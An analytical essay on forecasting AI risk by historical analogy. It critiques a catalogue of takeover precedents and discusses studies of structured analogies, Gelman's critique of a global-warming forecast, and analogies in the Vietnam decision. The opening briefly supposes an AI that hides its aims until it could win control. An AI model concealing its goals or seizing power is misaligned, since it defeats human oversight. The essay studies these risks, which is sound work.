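For some dangers, researchers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe by studying smaller events. Small wars and epidemics are much more common than large ones, so their frequency gives some idea of how likely an enormous one is. This is harder with AI. If a system would hide its aims until it could win, there might be few small takeovers beforehand. But people who expect a gradual loss of control can't explain a lack of small cases this way, because they should expect many minor cases first, with plenty of witnesses.

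### Whether many weak precedents add up

Another way to avoid depending on a single analogy is to collect many. One online essay, written with extensive help from an AI system, describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives several precedents for each. Its precedents for a takeover by a more capable party include Cortés, the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the East India Company, invasive species and the computer worm Stuxnet. The essay also lists Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023 and who returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

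The essay's stated aim is only to show that fears about superintelligence resemble failures that already happen, and its precedents do show this. One reader called the essay the reference to send to people who ask how an AI could actually take over, and it would work well for that purpose.

Many such cases together could also be strong evidence if they were independent and fairly chosen. Suppose each one made a general rule about power only slightly more believable, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Twenty would have a combined ratio of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, enough to raise someone's confidence in the rule from 50% to 87%.

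But these cases are neither independent nor a fair sample. Caesar and Napoleon both admired Alexander, and all three are on the list. More importantly, the essay selects for parties that won. The Bolsheviks took part in an armed rising in Petrograd in July 1917, three months before the one on the list, but it collapsed and Lenin went into hiding. German communists tried something similar in Berlin in January 1919, and the army crushed them within days.

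Counting cases by a fixed rule gives a different impression. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne listed 457 attempted coups around the world between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Even this count leaves out plots that were never attempted and officers who could have seized power but didn't want to. Most armies could easily defeat their own governments, but in established democracies they nearly always obey them. That obedience would be a good first entry in a rival catalogue.

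The essay's second group of precedents is meant to show that almost any ambitious goal leads to a pursuit of power. This group is more useful because its examples have so little in common, which makes the pattern more likely to extend to AI. Revolutionaries seized newspapers and courts whatever their beliefs. The Jesuits wanted to spread Catholic doctrine and became tutors and confessors to kings. The US Department of Homeland Security began with counterterrorism and took on immigration and cybersecurity as well. Even tumours, which don't want anything, redirect the body's blood supply to themselves.

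The writer still chose organisations that had expanded. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, controlled airline routes and fares for forty years, until its chairman campaigned to deregulate the industry, and it closed at the end of 1984. To find out how common such endings are, someone could take every agency a government created in a given decade and record how many grew beyond their original task. This would require no theory of superintelligence, and it would test the general rule better than collecting more examples of growth.

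### The accuracy of structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested experimentally whether a procedure for using analogies helps people predict the outcomes of conflicts. They used eight conflicts whose outcomes were known. Experts listed analogies to a conflict, rated how similar each was, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers.

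Suppose an expert is predicting whether a company will withdraw an AI product after an accident. She thinks of three earlier accidents and rates their similarity at 8, 5 and 4 out of 10. The company withdrew its product in the closest case but kept selling in the other two. The administrator who turns her ratings into a forecast will predict withdrawal if he follows the closest case, but continued sales, by 9 to 8, if he adds up the ratings for each outcome. He therefore has to choose the rule before he sees her answers. The procedure makes it harder for the expert to start from a conclusion and find a precedent for it, as Barnett accuses people of doing.

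| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts without the procedure | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts without the procedure did little better than chance. Working together did not improve the results.

An improvement of 14 percentage points would be valuable if it held up, but eight conflicts are a small sample. The average would have risen by the same amount if the procedure had raised accuracy to 88% on two of them and made no difference to the other six. The 60% is also hard to interpret, because those experts had first-hand experience of something similar and might have done better than the others without the procedure.

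The results probably don't carry over to AI takeover. Nobody has direct experience of a close analogy to it. The outcomes of the historical cases also don't match the possible outcomes for AI very well, since a conquest, an extinction and a change of factory layout are different kinds of outcome. Green and Armstrong could score their forecasts because the conflicts were over, but nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until then.

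The method suits smaller questions about AI much better. Researchers could use it to predict whether a regulator will fine a company after a given incident, or whether companies that have promised to admit outside inspectors will still admit them in two years. Such decisions have many precedents, as well as experts who took part in them. If the method did well on fifty such questions, researchers would have some reason to try it on harder ones.

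### The same method applied to global warming

Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to a long-range question, the danger of global warming. Gelman's *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* quotes their procedure. They asked experts with different viewpoints for earlier cases of widespread alarm about serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. They kept the 26 alarms that scientists, politicians and the media had endorsed and that came with calls for strong action. They then coded each one for how accurate its forecasts had been and whether government policy had helped.

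Gelman, a statistician, liked the general approach and checked how well the researchers had carried it out in the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. The researchers coded its forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that wiring prevents cancer, but Gelman's impression is that experts think it has no effect. The other was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, which he had researched himself. They gave that forecast the same code, but most experts think radon causes thousands of cancer deaths a year in the United States. They also coded government policy on radon as harmful, while a commenter on Gelman's post would have called its effect uncertain.

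Another commenter noticed that none of the 26 forecasts was coded as "accurate". No mechanical rule based on these codes can predict that the next alarm will be justified. By Laplace's rule, after 26 false alarms the next one has a 3.6% chance of being right. If we correct only radon's code to "accurate", the chance doubles to 7.1%.

Gelman also questioned whether such cases belong in the same class as global warming. Radon kills a limited number of people each year, whereas the feared effects of warming include the flooding of whole cities. He was willing to believe that small risks can teach us about large ones, as long as the extrapolation is an explicit part of the model.

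Fixed steps therefore don't remove bias if the same people choose the criteria and assign the codes. It would help to have people who don't know the study's purpose code the cases, and to publish the results under several sets of criteria. We also have good physical models of global warming, and the commenter's ranking is right there because a well-tested model of the atmosphere should outrank a list of past scares. AI has no comparable model, which makes such a list more tempting to use but no more accurate.

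### Korea, Munich and the decision to fight in Vietnam

Analogies can affect major decisions even when nobody turns them into forecasts. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that when American officials decided to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam, historical analogies helped them define the problem, judge what was at stake and estimate whether each option would work.

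Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher, because it suggested that a small concession would lead to a much larger war. Korea had more influence on how the United States fought. In 1950 American troops had stopped a communist invasion of South Korea, but when they advanced into the North, China entered the war. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson chose to increase the bombing gradually and to fight on the ground only in South Vietnam, although some of his advisers wanted a much heavier attack. Khong thinks the general policy of containing communism can explain why Johnson intervened, but the Korean analogy is needed to explain why he chose this form of intervention.

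Sceptics suspect that officials decided first and used history to justify the decision. Khong answers that officials used the same analogies in private meetings as in speeches, and that the Korean War analogy fits the option Johnson picked better than the ones he rejected. This is better evidence than most case histories offer. But a government that had recently fought China would have been wary of fighting it again even if nobody had compared the two wars, so it is hard to say how much the analogy influenced the decision.

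Some officials challenged the comparison with Korea. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote in 1964 that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line. He preferred the example of the French, who had lost their war in Vietnam in 1954. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent Johnson a memo that listed the differences between the French and American situations and concluded that the French defeat was not a useful analogy. Johnson's advisers never applied the same scrutiny to the Korean analogy with much effect, although Ball had already explained how the two wars differed.

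Khong concludes that policymakers tend to pick analogies for their surface similarities and to keep them after others have pointed out the flaws. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May had suggested that officials guard against this by writing down how a precedent resembles the present case and how it differs before they use it. In 1965 the same officials would have had to do this for both Korea and the French war.
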